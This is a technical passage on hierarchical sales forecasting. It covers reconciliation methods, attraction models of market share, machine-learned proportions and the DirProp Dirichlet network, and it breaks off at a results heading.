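Athanasopoulos and colleagues compared five methods for forecasting Australian domestic tourism, using hierarchies by region and by purpose of travel. The methods were bottom-up, two top-down methods with historical proportions, forecast proportions, and optimal combination, which adjusts the forecasts of all series at once. The researchers made the base forecasts with exponential smoothing. Forecast proportions and optimal combination did best. Software by Hyndman and colleagues now uses forecast proportions as its default top-down method because, according to OTexts, they tend to work better than the alternatives.

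In the quarterly tourism test from the previous section, Hyndman and colleagues left out forecast proportions and used ARIMA instead of exponential smoothing. They fitted each model to the first 24 quarters, forecast up to eight quarters ahead, then added a quarter to the data and repeated. This gave 24 forecasts for one quarter ahead and 17 for eight quarters ahead. The table gives the average percentage errors at these two horizons.

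| Level | Series | One quarter ahead: top-down | Bottom-up | Optimal combination | Eight quarters ahead: top-down | Bottom-up | Optimal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Purpose of travel | 4 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| State | 28 | 40.2 | 28.4 | 31.3 | 43.2 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| Capital city or elsewhere | 56 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 52.4 | 45.1 | 50.9 |

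The fixed split's disadvantage against bottom-up at the leaves narrowed from 10.8 points to 7.2 because separate models lose accuracy faster as the horizon grows. Optimal combination beat bottom-up at the leaves only for forecasts four quarters ahead, at 37.9 against 40.5. Over the whole test, these two methods did not differ statistically significantly, but top-down differed significantly from both.

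The case for forecast proportions therefore rests on a single test by Athanasopoulos and colleagues, which used aggregated travel data with strong seasonality and few zeros. That is weak evidence that the method works for slow-selling items in a shop.

### Reconciliation, the general form

Optimal combination belongs to a wider family of methods called reconciliation. The forecaster starts with base forecasts $\hat{y}_n$ for all series and looks for the closest set of forecasts $y_n$ that adds up:

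$$\min_y\; \tfrac12\sum_n w_n\,(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad A y = 0.$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ sets one parent minus its children equal to zero. The weight $w_n$ is the penalty for changing series $n$. For a single family, each series absorbs a part of the gap in proportion to $1/w_n$, so series with high weights hardly change.

Hyndman and colleagues used equal weights. They assumed that forecast errors add up across the hierarchy as the data do, and proved that the best adjustment then depends only on the shape of the hierarchy. In the example, the total of 200 exceeds the children's sum by 20. Equal weights lower the total by 5 and raise each of the three children by 5, which gives a total of 195 and children of 35, 55 and 105.

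Equal weights raise the smallest child by 17% but the largest by 5%. This may explain why optimal combination did worse than bottom-up on small tourism series, where the same absolute shift is a larger percentage error.

Forecast proportions come from a different choice of weights. Hold the total fixed at $F$ and minimise the squared changes to the children, each divided by the child's own forecast:

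$$\min_y \sum_i \frac{(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\hat{y}_i}\;\;\text{with}\;\;\sum_i y_i=F \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{2(y_i-\hat{y}_i)}{\hat{y}_i}=\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_i=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)\hat{y}_i$$

$$F=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)\sum_j\hat{y}_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_i=\frac{\hat{y}_i}{\sum_j\hat{y}_j}\,F$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every child because the children share one constraint. Their forecasts therefore all grow or shrink by the same factor, exactly as in the split by forecast proportions.

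Least squares usually weights each series by the inverse of its error variance, so these weights imply that a child's error variance is proportional to its forecast, as it is for Poisson sales. Fixing the total treats its forecast as free of error. The proportional split therefore makes sense when the children's errors are unrelated and Poisson-like and the forecast of the total is much more accurate than theirs.

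If errors are instead proportional to the size of a series, the weights should be $1/\hat{y}_i^2$. The largest child then absorbs most of the gap, and the forecasts become 31.3, 53.7 and 114.9.

### Top-down and bottom-up as two limits

In February 2026, researchers mainly at Amazon extended the link between weights and proportions to whole trees. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation*, set the weight of each series to

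$$w_n=\frac{M^{H(n)}}{\hat{y}_n},$$

where $H(n)$ is the height of the series above the lowest level and $M$ is a constant. They proved that as $M$ grows without limit, the least-squares solution converges to the top-down split by forecast proportions. If the exponent is instead the depth below the root, the solution converges to bottom-up.

The table shows how this works for the example family.

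| Weights | Total | Smallest child | Middle child | Largest child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up limit | 180.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Depth, $M=10$ | 181.7 | 30.3 | 50.5 | 100.9 |
| $M=1$ | 189.5 | 31.6 | 52.6 | 105.3 |
| Height, $M=10$ | 198.0 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 110.0 |
| Top-down limit | 200.0 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 111.1 |

When $M$ is very large, the penalty for changing a parent's forecast is far larger than for changing its children's. The parent is then in effect fixed, so the problem for each family is the one solved in the derivation above. The proof shows that in the limit the ratio of final to base forecast is the same for all siblings.

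A forecaster can therefore mix top-down and bottom-up by using intermediate weights, and past accuracy can help choose the weights. The theorem does not show which weights give the best forecasts, since it concerns the arithmetic of the adjustment and makes no assumption about future sales.

### Hierarchies that overlap

The top-down limit requires a tree in which each series has at most one parent, so it does not apply to M5, where a product's sales in one store count toward both the store's total and the product's national total. If the store's forecast implies scaling its products up by 10% and the product's national forecast implies scaling that product down by 5%, no proportional split satisfies both.

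Least squares still has a solution, because it can include any number of adding-up conditions, but with overlapping parents the solution can contain negative sales. Wang and colleagues give an example with two parents, each with a forecast of 1. Each parent has one child of its own with a forecast of 5, and they share a third child with a forecast of 1. With weights of $1/\hat{y}_n$, the solution raises both parents to 1.625, lowers their own children to 1.875 and lowers the shared child to −0.25. Both adding-up conditions reduce the shared child's forecast, and the combined reduction is larger than the forecast itself. In a single family with positive forecasts, the same weights never produce a negative result.

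Overlapping hierarchies therefore need an explicit rule that no forecast may be negative, and a formula no longer suffices. Wang and colleagues tested this on a large retailer's forecasts for 18 months, which came from five separate teams. The forecasts covered individual items by week, product groups by day, and broader categories by day or month. The problem had 4.2 billion forecasts and 47,213 adding-up conditions.

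On a machine with eight terabytes of memory, the formula without the rule took 17 minutes. Two iterative methods that nearly eliminated negative values took about 6.5 and 8 hours. Reconciliation at this size is therefore feasible, provided the weights are simple.

### Error covariances and minimum-trace reconciliation

So far each series has had a weight of its own, which ignores any relation between errors. In 2019, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman proposed minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, which uses the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the base forecast errors. Among all linear adjustments that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, it minimises the sum of the error variances over all series. (That sum is the trace of the covariance matrix of the adjusted errors, hence the name.) The solution is

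$$y=\hat{y}-\Sigma A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\hat{y}.$$

For one family, this amounts to a regression on the gap $g$, the parent's base forecast minus the sum of its children's. If $e_n$ is the amount by which the forecast of series $n$ is too high, then

$$y_n=\hat{y}_n-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e_n,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}\,g.$$

Suppose the error variances in the example are 100 for the total and 30, 50 and 100 for the children, and the errors are uncorrelated. The gap then has a variance of 280, and the adjusted forecasts are 192.9 for the total and 32.1, 53.6 and 107.1 for the children. If the two smaller children's errors instead have a covariance of 20 (a correlation of about 0.5), perhaps because both products sell more in good weather, their forecasts rise further, to 33.1 and 54.4, while the largest child's falls to 106.3. A positive gap suggests that the children's forecasts are too low,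 and positively correlated errors account for more of the gap.

The difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$. M5 has 42,840 series, so $\Sigma$ has about 918 million distinct variances and covariances, but there are only about 1,900 days of history. A covariance matrix computed directly from 1,900 days of errors has a rank of at most 1,900. The formula has to invert a matrix with one row for each of the 12,350 series above the leaves, which is impossible when the rank is that low. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary optimisation packages can handle M5 one period at a time, so the computing is manageable.

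The same shortage of data affects much smaller problems. A tourism experiment in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) has 525 series, so 138,075 variances and covariances must be estimated from 96 months of errors at a time. Forecasters usually shrink the covariances towards zero and keep the variances, which makes the covariance matrix invertible. On a small tourism hierarchy, *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) found that MinT forecast the leaves worse with the raw covariances than with the shrunken ones.

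Shrinkage can suppress small correlations that matter in retail. With 1,900 days of data, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.02, so a true correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect. Yet a correlation that small more than doubles the relative deviation of the total of 400 slow-selling items. Shrinking all such correlations towards zero makes the item errors look more independent than they are and so understates the uncertainty of their sum.

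Using the covariances did little to improve accuracy in tests on tourism data. The table, from *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024), gives the error for the national total as a percentage of the bottom-up error, so lower is better.

| Weights | One quarter ahead | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.4 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| Variances only | 88.0 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
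| Shrunken covariances | 85.5 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 89.0 |

All three beat bottom-up by 7% to 15%, but shrunken covariances did no better than equal weights overall. In the Gaussian study's test, equal weights did best, followed by MinT and then variances alone.

At Amazon's scale, a full covariance matrix would have nearly nine quintillion distinct entries, so Wang and colleagues set one weight per series by judgement. Each weight was an importance value (1 for items, 1,000 for daily group forecasts and 50,000 for monthly ones) divided by the square of the forecast. For one segment of products, the reconciled forecasts had an average percentage error of 0.0082, between the 0.0003 of the best input and the 0.0120 of the worst. Raising the weights of the most accurate inputs lowered the error to 0.0028, still about nine times that of the best input. They did not compare the result with a simple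 proportional split or measure accuracy for individual items.

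## Single-valued proportions predicted by machine learning

Forecast proportions can reflect a promotion or a launch, but they require a base forecast for every child. A learned proportion model instead predicts the proportions directly, one per child for each future period. It trains on past periods, for which both the inputs and the resulting proportions are known.

### The learning problem

The model predicts next period's proportions for the children of one parent. Its inputs can be anything the forecaster has in advance, such as recent proportions, the parent's past sales and forecast, planned prices and promotions, and the calendar. The predicted proportions must be non-negative and sum to one.

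Training also needs an error measure, and the choice leads back to the historical rules. Suppose a model has no inputs at all, so it can only give child $i$ a constant $p_i$. If $a_{i,t}$ is the child's actual proportion in period $t$ and $w_t$ the weight of that period, then

$$\min_{p_i}\sum_t w_t\,(a_{i,t}-p_i)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_i=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,a_{i,t}}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

For a model without inputs, weighting the squared errors in the proportion equally gives the averaged proportion, weighting them by the parent's sales $Y_t$ gives the overall proportion, and weighting them by $Y_t^2$ gives the historical rule that minimises past squared errors. A model with inputs requires the same choice of weights. With equal weights, a Tuesday on which the bakery sold only one jar of jam counts as much as a Saturday with 100 sales. Weighting by $Y_t^2$ converts the squared errors in the proportion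 into squared errors in items sold.

Predicting proportions does not remove the noise of sparse series. If an item sells 0.25 units a day on average and its family sells 10, the item's proportion is zero on 78% of days and around a tenth on most of the others. A model trained only on that family has about as little to learn from as a model of the item's sales.

### Making the outputs add up

Some models satisfy the sum condition automatically. Least-squares regressions with a constant and the same inputs for every child give predictions that sum to one, because the targets sum to one in every period, though some predictions can be negative. A single decision tree that predicts the whole vector averages past vectors of proportions, so its predictions are nonnegative and sum to one. Other models fitted separately for each child generally don't guarantee that predictions are nonnegative or that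 they sum to one.

The simplest way to make the predicted proportions sum to one is to divide each by their total. Raw predictions of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.11 add up to 1.1 and become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As with forecast proportions, this fails if any raw prediction is negative or if all are zero.

Neural networks usually apply a softmax instead. The network gives each child a score $z_i$, which can be any number, and the proportion is

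$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give attractions of 6, 3 and 1, which produce the bakery's 60/30/10 split. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the forecaster has to leave products that are not on sale out of the softmax. A model that uses shared parameters to compute each child's score from that child's own inputs can handle a family that gains or loses a member, whereas a network with one fixed output per child needs retraining.

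The third approach predicts the children's sales and adds a penalty during training when their sum doesn't match the parent's. The forecasts then add up approximately, and a final rescaling can make them add up exactly.

### Attraction models of market share

Marketing researchers worked on this problem long before machine learning reached hierarchical forecasting. A brand's market share is its proportion of the sales in its market. Attraction models set it to the brand's attraction $A_i$ divided by the sum over all brands:

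$$s_i=\frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}.$$

The textbook chapter *Understanding Market Shares* gives two common forms. In the multiplicative competitive interaction (MCI) model, $A_i$ is a product of powers of price, advertising and other variables. In the multinomial logit model, $A_i$ is the exponential of a weighted sum of these variables, so the model is a softmax with linear scores.

In the chapter's example, three firms have market shares of 28.67%, 32.72% and 38.61%. The second firm cuts its price from \$11.30 to \$10.00. With a price exponent of −1.8, its attraction rises by a factor of $(11.30/10.00)^{1.8}=1.25$, and its market share rises to 37.73%. The other two firms' shares fall to 26.54% and 35.74%, so each firm loses 7.4% of its original share.

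This equal percentage loss follows from the model's form. Bell, Keeney and Little (1975) derived the formula from four assumptions, one of which is that the effect of a given change in one brand's attraction on another brand's market share doesn't depend on which brand changed. The chapter notes that critics have disputed this assumption. For example, a promotion on one chocolate cake probably takes more from other chocolate cakes than from bread.

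The model looks non-linear, but a transformation makes it an ordinary regression. For the MCI model with variables $X_{ki}$, dividing by the geometric means over the brands (marked with a tilde) and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{s_i}{\tilde s}=\alpha_i^*+\sum_k\beta_k\log\frac{X_{ki}}{\tilde X_k}+\varepsilon_i^*.$$

This works for brands with steady sales. For a sparse item, $s_i$ is zero in most periods and its logarithm does not exist.

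The sum condition seems to improve accuracy as well as consistency. Nakanishi and Cooper (1982) found that the MCI model predicted better than several similar models whose market shares did not sum to one. Researchers disagreed for longer about whether any of these models beat a simple extrapolation of past market shares. Brodie and de Kluyver (1987) found that the extrapolation often did better for 15 brands in three markets, and Danaher and Brodie later derived conditions under which to expect this.

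Part of the disagreement came from the data. Kumar and Heath (1990), in *A comparative study of market share models using disaggregate data*, used weekly scanner data and included promotions. Their models beat the extrapolations, and attraction models did best overall. When they left out important variables, plain linear models did better than attraction models.

*Forecasting performance of market share models* (1994) tested models on scanner data for saltine crackers, baking chips, diapers and toilet tissue. Attraction models again forecast best, even when competitors' prices and promotions were themselves forecasts. But when those forecasts had large errors, the simple extrapolation beat every model. A retailer that splits its own total has an advantage over a brand manager because it sets the shelf prices of all the children.

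Iyer and Dabbeeru built a brand-switching step on the attraction structure in 2026, so the idea is still in use.

### Boosted trees on promoted goods

In 2019, Mahdi Abolghasemi and co-authors trained machine-learning models to predict proportions and compared them with the standard hierarchical methods. They used 120 weeks of sales for 61 hierarchies of fast-moving consumer goods, each with a total at the top, retailers below it, and the retailers' distribution centres at the bottom. Promotions dominated these series, and seasonality was weak. A retailer and its distribution centres ran each promotion in the same period, but the centres' proportions still changed over time.

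The researchers used a middle-out design. An ARIMA model with price as an input forecast each retailer's sales, and a second model turned those sales into proportions for the retailer's distribution centres. The second model was a neural network with one hidden layer, a support vector regression (a method that ignores errors below a set size) or XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. The researchers trained one model per retailer on 112 weeks and tested on the last eight. They state that using one model per family makes the proportions sum to one. Boosted trees and support vector regression don't guarantee this, because they normally fit each child separately and then need a rescaling.

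The table gives the median sMAPE for the distribution centres. sMAPE divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. All base forecasts came from ARIMA models that included price.

| Method | One week ahead | Average, weeks 1–4 | Average, weeks 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost proportions | 25.54 | 26.26 | 29.02 |
| Support vector proportions | 25.69 | 26.78 | 29.63 |
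| Neural network proportions | 27.07 | 29.00 | 31.78 |
| Retailer forecast, averaged proportions | 27.39 | 29.08 | 32.09 |
| Total forecast, averaged proportions | 31.68 | 31.53 | 34.47 |
| Total forecast, forecast proportions | 27.07 | 28.78 | 32.32 |
| Bottom-up | 26.94 | 28.05 | 31.36 |
| Optimal combination, variances only | 26.59 | 28.00 | 31.32 |
| Optimal combination, shrunken covariances | 26.80 | 28.03 | 31.37 |

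The first four rows share practically the same retailer forecasts, so any difference between them comes from the split. XGBoost lowered the error by 7% one week ahead and by about 10% over the longer horizons. The neural network lowered it by at most about 1%. It may have had too little training data, with 112 rows per retailer.

With exact proportions, each distribution centre would have the same percentage error as its retailer. Over eight weeks, the median error was 28.96 for the retailers and 29.02 for the centres with XGBoost proportions, so a better split could have reduced the centres' error very little. With averaged proportions, the centres' error was about three points higher than the retailers'.

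The proportion models beat the methods that forecast every distribution centre by 7% over eight weeks, and they were ahead at every horizon. The other methods had price as an input for each centre. The proportion models used only the retailer's sales, an approach that *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* criticises for ignoring useful information in the rest of the hierarchy. Their gain therefore did not come from richer inputs. It probably arose because, when a retailer's sales jump, a promotion is on, and its centres divide promoted sales differently from ordinary ones.

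The evidence is also limited because the test covers a single eight-week period and the published errors are medians over all 61 hierarchies, which do not show whether the more volatile hierarchies gained more. Starting from the middle level also made the top-level forecast less accurate, with an eight-week error of 18.64 against 15.80 for forecasting the total directly. The researchers did not try a learned split of the more accurate direct forecast.

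### A network that outputs the children's sales

In *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series*, Mancuso, Piccialli and Sudoso (2020) also trained a model to split a parent series among its children, but their model outputs the children's sales directly, without computing proportions.

The network has two branches. One is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the parent's recent values, including the value for the day to be split. The other takes the explanatory variables, such as each child's promotions and the day of the week. A final layer combines the two branches and outputs one number per child, which can be negative.

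If $e_i$ is child $i$'s error in one period, the training loss for that period is

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i e_i^2+\alpha\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2,\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

This expands to $\sum_i e_i^2+\sum_{i<j}e_ie_j$. Two children with errors of +5 and +5 give a loss of 75, while errors of +5 and −5 give 25. The penalty therefore includes the products of errors, which, according to Ma and Fildes, item-level training leaves out. The researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5 without tuning it. In their tests, the children missed the parent's forecast by less than 0.001.

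They tried two versions. One network can split the root directly among the leaves, or a separate network can split each parent among its children, level by level. They tested both on three datasets:

- Pasta sales in an Italian grocery store, with 118 items of four brands, daily from 2014 to 2018. Most items are sparse, and a marker shows whether each one was on promotion.
- Electricity use at 24 meters in the Swiss town of Rolle, every ten minutes for about a year, with weather data.
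- Walmart sales from M5, summed to 30 combinations of store and category. The inputs were the calendar, events and SNAP days, without prices.

The error measure was MASE, the absolute error divided by the absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data. The table gives the average MASE at each level.

| Level | Bottom-up | Averaged proportions | Forecast proportions | MinT | One network | Network per parent |
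|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta brands | 1.189 | 1.395 | 1.135 | 0.859 | 0.759 | 0.720 |
| Pasta items | 0.981 | 0.949 | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.644 | 0.697 |
| Electricity meters | 1.261 | 1.436 | 1.350 | 1.252 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Walmart states | 0.766 | 0.947 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.601 | 0.559 |
| Walmart stores | 0.776 | 1.109 | 0.804 | 0.777 | 0.615 | 0.588 |
| Walmart store categories | 0.765 | 1.132 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.690 | 0.679 |

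The electricity data have only two levels, so the two versions are identical. The networks had the lowest average error at every level below the root. On pasta items, the single network's error was 26% lower than MinT's and 32% lower than that of averaged proportions. On Walmart store categories, where the series are dense and bottom-up does well, the best network's error was 11% lower than bottom-up's.

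Walmart's three state forecasts add up to the forecast of the total, so their combined absolute error must be at least as large as the total's. Yet the total scores 0.782 and the states average 0.559. Both scores can be right only if the naive errors used to scale them partly cancel across states, making the total's naive error at most 79% of the three states' combined naive error. That is possible, but Walmart's states share a strong weekly cycle and many holidays, so the size of this gain deserves a second check.

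### Better proportions or more information

The 2019 experiment isolates the effect of the split fairly well, because the learned and averaged proportions start from the same retailer forecasts. Mancuso and colleagues changed several things at once. Their averaged proportions ignored promotions and weather, so the poor results of those proportions are weak evidence of how well a network splits a total. Their comparison with bottom-up, forecast proportions and MinT is fairer, because they chose each base forecast by cross-validation from a set that included models with the same explanatory variables.

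Even there, each base model forecast one series at a time, while a single network took the promotions of all 118 pasta items as inputs. The researchers attribute bottom-up's poor result on the pasta data to flat base forecasts for sparse items. They did not test a pooled item-level model of the kind that won M5, which would not have had that problem. Their gain could therefore come from splitting a good total or from training on all the items together, and their tests don't separate the two.

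Both studies also trained their models on actual parent sales but used forecast parent sales to make predictions. Suppose an office party buys 20 extra cakes on an ordinary day. The total is 120 and the proportion of cakes is 42%, so the model learns that cakes make up a larger proportion of sales when the total is high. If the forecast for a sunny Saturday is 120 because everything sells 20% more, the model will predict too many cakes. Training on past forecasts of the parent would avoid this. *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* trains on past forecasts in a related method. It fits one tree model per leaf, using past out-of-sample forecasts of every series in the hierarchy as inputs, then predicts the leaf's value and sums upwards.

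Later work by some of the same researchers likewise moved away from proportions. In *Machine learning applications in hierarchical time series forecasting*, Abolghasemi, Tarr and Bergmeir (2024) forecast all the leaves at once with one model that takes prices and promotions from every level. They tested it on 55 sets of consumer-goods series and the 3,049 products of M5, and report reliable forecasts, especially under deep discounts. *GMP-AR* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses past proportions only as inputs to a network that forecasts values, for a hierarchy of ten-minute, half-hour and hourly totals.

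### The cake promotion with learned proportions

For the bakery's promotion Saturday, an attraction model starts from the ordinary attractions of 6, 3 and 1. If cakes made up half of sales in past promotions, the trained model multiplies the attraction of cakes by 7/3 whenever the promotion input is on, which gives 6, 7 and 1. The table compares this model with the earlier methods and with two weaker versions of a learned split.

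| Method | Bread | Cakes | Jam | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 50 | 60 | 10 | |
| Fixed split | 72 | 36 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Forecast proportions | 55.4 | 55.4 | 9.2 | 0.09 |
| Learned, with promotion input | 51.4 | 60 | 8.6 | 0.02 |
| Learned, with only the total as input | 61 | 48 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Learned, with promotion input, total forecast at 100 | 42.9 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.17 |

The first learned model is slightly off on bread and jam because it makes both lose the same percentage, while the promotion took only from bread. A model with a separate promotion effect for each product could fit this exactly but would need more parameters.

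Half of the past Saturdays with 120 sales were cake promotions, and the other half were holidays with the usual mix. A model given only the total cannot distinguish the two, so it predicts the average of their proportions. This matters less when every jump in the total has the same cause, as was mostly true for the promoted goods in the 2019 study.

In the last row, the forecast of the total ignores the promotion, so every product's forecast is a sixth lower than the same model's forecast with the correct total. Van Heerde, Gupta and Wittink, cited by Iyer and Dabbeeru, found that only about a third of the extra units sold in a promotion come from other brands. The bakery is consistent with this, since cakes gain 30 sales and bread loses 10. A model of the proportions only divides the total, so the forecast of the total has to include the other 20 sales.

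The table also assumes that the bakery has run this promotion often enough to measure its effect. After one promotion Saturday with 120 sales, chance alone leaves the predicted number of cakes off by about 5.5, and this error falls to about 2.7 after four such Saturdays.

Proportions are even harder to predict when a discount is deeper than any in the training data. Suppose all past promotions cut the price by 20%, and the next one cuts it by 40%. An MCI model fitted to these data predicts that cakes will make up 75% of sales, and a logit model that is linear in price predicts 70%. Boosted trees cannot extrapolate, so they predict 50%, the same as for a 20% discount.

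## A neural network that predicts a distribution of proportions

The learned models described so far give each child one proportion per period. A baker who expects cakes to make up 30% of sales also needs to know whether 20% or 45% would be surprising, because the number to bake depends on the risk of running out. DirProp, a neural network, predicts a distribution over the possible splits. Das and three colleagues at Google published it in 2023, in the same paper as their theorem on fixed splits. The theorem does not cover predicted proportions, so the evidence for the network is experimental. *A Deep Top-Down Approach to Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reports more experiments, with an earlier design of the network.

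### The Dirichlet distribution

DirProp describes its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, the distribution over sets of proportions used in the theorem's example. With one positive parameter $\beta_i$ for each child, its density is

$$f(a_1,\dots,a_K)=\frac{1}{B(\beta)}\prod_i a_i^{\beta_i-1},\qquad B(\beta)=\frac{\prod_i\Gamma(\beta_i)}{\Gamma\!\left(\sum_i\beta_i\right)}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, and $B(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\beta_0$ is the sum of the parameters, child $i$'s proportion has the mean and variance

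$$m_i=\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_0},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(a_i)=\frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{\beta_0+1}.$$

The relative sizes of the parameters therefore set the expected split. Their sum, called the concentration, sets how closely the actual splits cluster around it. The table shows three distributions for the bakery, all with an expected split of 60/30/10.

| | Low concentration | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
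| Parameters for bread, cakes and jam | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6, 3, 1 | 60, 30, 10 |
| Standard deviation, bread | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation, cakes | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation, jam | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Days with jam below 1% of sales | 62% | 9% | 0% |

At high concentration, jam makes up between 5% and 16% of sales on about 19 days in 20. At low concentration, one product often makes up nearly all of a day's sales, and bread makes up more than 99% on 12% of days.

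A concentration of 10 gives the proportions the same variances as 11 customers who each pick a product at random. If the proportions vary that much at a bakery with 100 sales a day, its customers' tastes must shift from day to day.

A computer samples a split by drawing one gamma-distributed number per child, with shape parameter $\beta_i$ for child $i$, and dividing each number by the sum of them all. For example, draws of 6.6, 4.2 and 1.2 give proportions of 55%, 35% and 10%.

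The distribution has a single concentration for the whole family, so for a given expected split it can't keep bread's proportion steady while sales shift between cakes and jam. It also makes every pair of proportions negatively correlated. For cakes and jam, the correlation is −0.22 at any concentration, even if customers tend to buy the two together.

### From recent sales to Dirichlet parameters

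Each training example covers one family, a parent and all its children, over a stretch of past days and the days that follow. For M5, Das and colleagues use only the product hierarchy, which has a total, 3 categories, 7 departments and 3,049 items. This gives 11 families, some with hundreds of children. Favorita has 371 families. DirProp is a pooled model that uses the same network weights for every family, so its size does not grow with the number of series.

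An encoder, a small feed-forward network, processes each child separately. Its inputs are the child's past proportions, the parent's past sales, the weekday, the month and the distance to holidays. They also include SNAP days for M5 and oil prices for Favorita. Das and colleagues tried histories of 28 to 140 days and chose 28 days for M5 and 70 for Favorita.

The experiments did not use item prices or promotions as inputs, although the design could include them. The tested version of DirProp would therefore have no information about the bakery's cake promotion until it affected recent proportions.

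Attention layers then mix information across siblings. For each child, a layer computes three vectors from the encoding: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The child's new encoding is a weighted average of all the values in the family,

$$\sum_j w_{ij}v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A child draws most on the siblings whose keys match its query. DirProp uses three such layers for both retail datasets, with 16 sets of weights side by side for M5 and eight for Favorita. It adds one more column to the family, a placeholder with no history of its own, which collects information from the children for the parent's forecast.

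A decoder turns each child's mixed encoding into a summary for every future day. A last small network combines that summary with the day's calendar information into one score $z_i$, and the Dirichlet parameter is $\beta_i=e^{z_i}$. The expected proportions are therefore

$$m_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

the same softmax as in an attraction model. A softmax throws away the overall level of the scores, whereas here the level sets the concentration. Adding 2.3 to every score leaves the expected split alone and multiplies the concentration by ten, which turns the medium column of the table above into the high one.

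Attention also removes a weakness of attraction models, in which a rise in one product's score reduces every sibling's share by the same percentage. With attention, a recent jump in chocolate cake sales can lower lemon cake's score without changing bread's.

### The parent's forecast and the two losses

From the placeholder column and the parent's own past sales, another decoder predicts the parent's value. Its output is a negative binomial distribution, a distribution for counts that vary more than Poisson counts do. With success probability $q$ and size $r$, the chance of selling $k$ units is

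$$P(k)=\frac{\Gamma(k+r)}{\Gamma(k+1)\,\Gamma(r)}\,(1-q)^k q^r.$$

If the mean is $\mu$, the variance is $\mu+\mu^2/r$. A bakery total with a mean of 100 and $r=33$ has a standard deviation of about 20, about twice that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. For the parent, the loss is the average negative log-probability of its actual sales. For the children, it is the average negative log-density of their actual proportions:

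$$-\frac1F\sum_{s=1}^{F}\log f(a_s+\varepsilon;\,\beta_s).$$

Here $F$ is the number of future days and $a_s$ holds the proportions on day $s$.

A more concentrated distribution has a lower loss only when the actual proportions are close to the predicted ones. On a Saturday that splits exactly 60/30/10, the high-concentration distribution has a loss of −4.8 and the medium one −2.4. On the promotion Saturday, with sales of 50, 60 and 10, their losses are 3.6 and −1.6. If every ordinary Saturday split exactly 60/30/10, the high-concentration distribution would have the lower average loss as long as fewer than about a third of Saturdays had promotions.

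When a child sells nothing, its proportion is zero and the loss is undefined, because it takes the logarithm of each proportion. Adding the small constant $\varepsilon$ to each proportion avoids this. The size of $\varepsilon$ determines how heavily the loss penalizes predicting sales for a product that sold none, and sparse families contain many such products. If a child with no sales has a parameter of 2, for example, its factor in the density adds 6.9 to the loss when $\varepsilon$ is a thousandth and 13.8 when it is a millionth.

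The children's loss also isn't weighted by sales, so a day with low sales in a small family counts as much as a day with high sales in a large one, as with the averaged proportion.

### Sampling down the tree

To forecast a day, DirProp draws a root total from its negative binomial distribution, then draws a split for each family and multiplies down the hierarchy. Suppose the root draw is 112 and the split is 55/35/10. Bread gets 61.6, cakes 39.2 and jam 11.2. If cakes then split 70/30 between chocolate and lemon, those get 27.4 and 11.8. In every outcome drawn this way, the values in each family sum to their parent's value. The forecast for each series is the quantiles of its values across many outcomes.

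The forecast uses a negative binomial distribution only for the root. The networks also learn to predict every other parent, but those predictions only help shape the shared weights during training.

The uncertainty of a lower-level forecast comes from both the total and the proportion. If the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a fixed proportion of 0.3 gives cakes a standard deviation of 6. If the proportion instead has a Dirichlet distribution with mean 0.3, the standard deviation is 7.6 at a concentration of 100 and 15 at a concentration of 10.

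DirProp's draws are independent in two ways that real sales are not. The Dirichlet parameters do not depend on the root draw, so the expected split is the same whether the simulated day is busy or quiet, whereas a real cake promotion changes both the total and the split. DirProp also has a separate distribution for each day, with nothing to connect Monday's split to Tuesday's. If an item's proportion stays unexpectedly low all week, independent daily draws will understate the uncertainty in its weekly sales. The published scores are for single days, so they do not measure this error.

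### Results on M5 and Favorita

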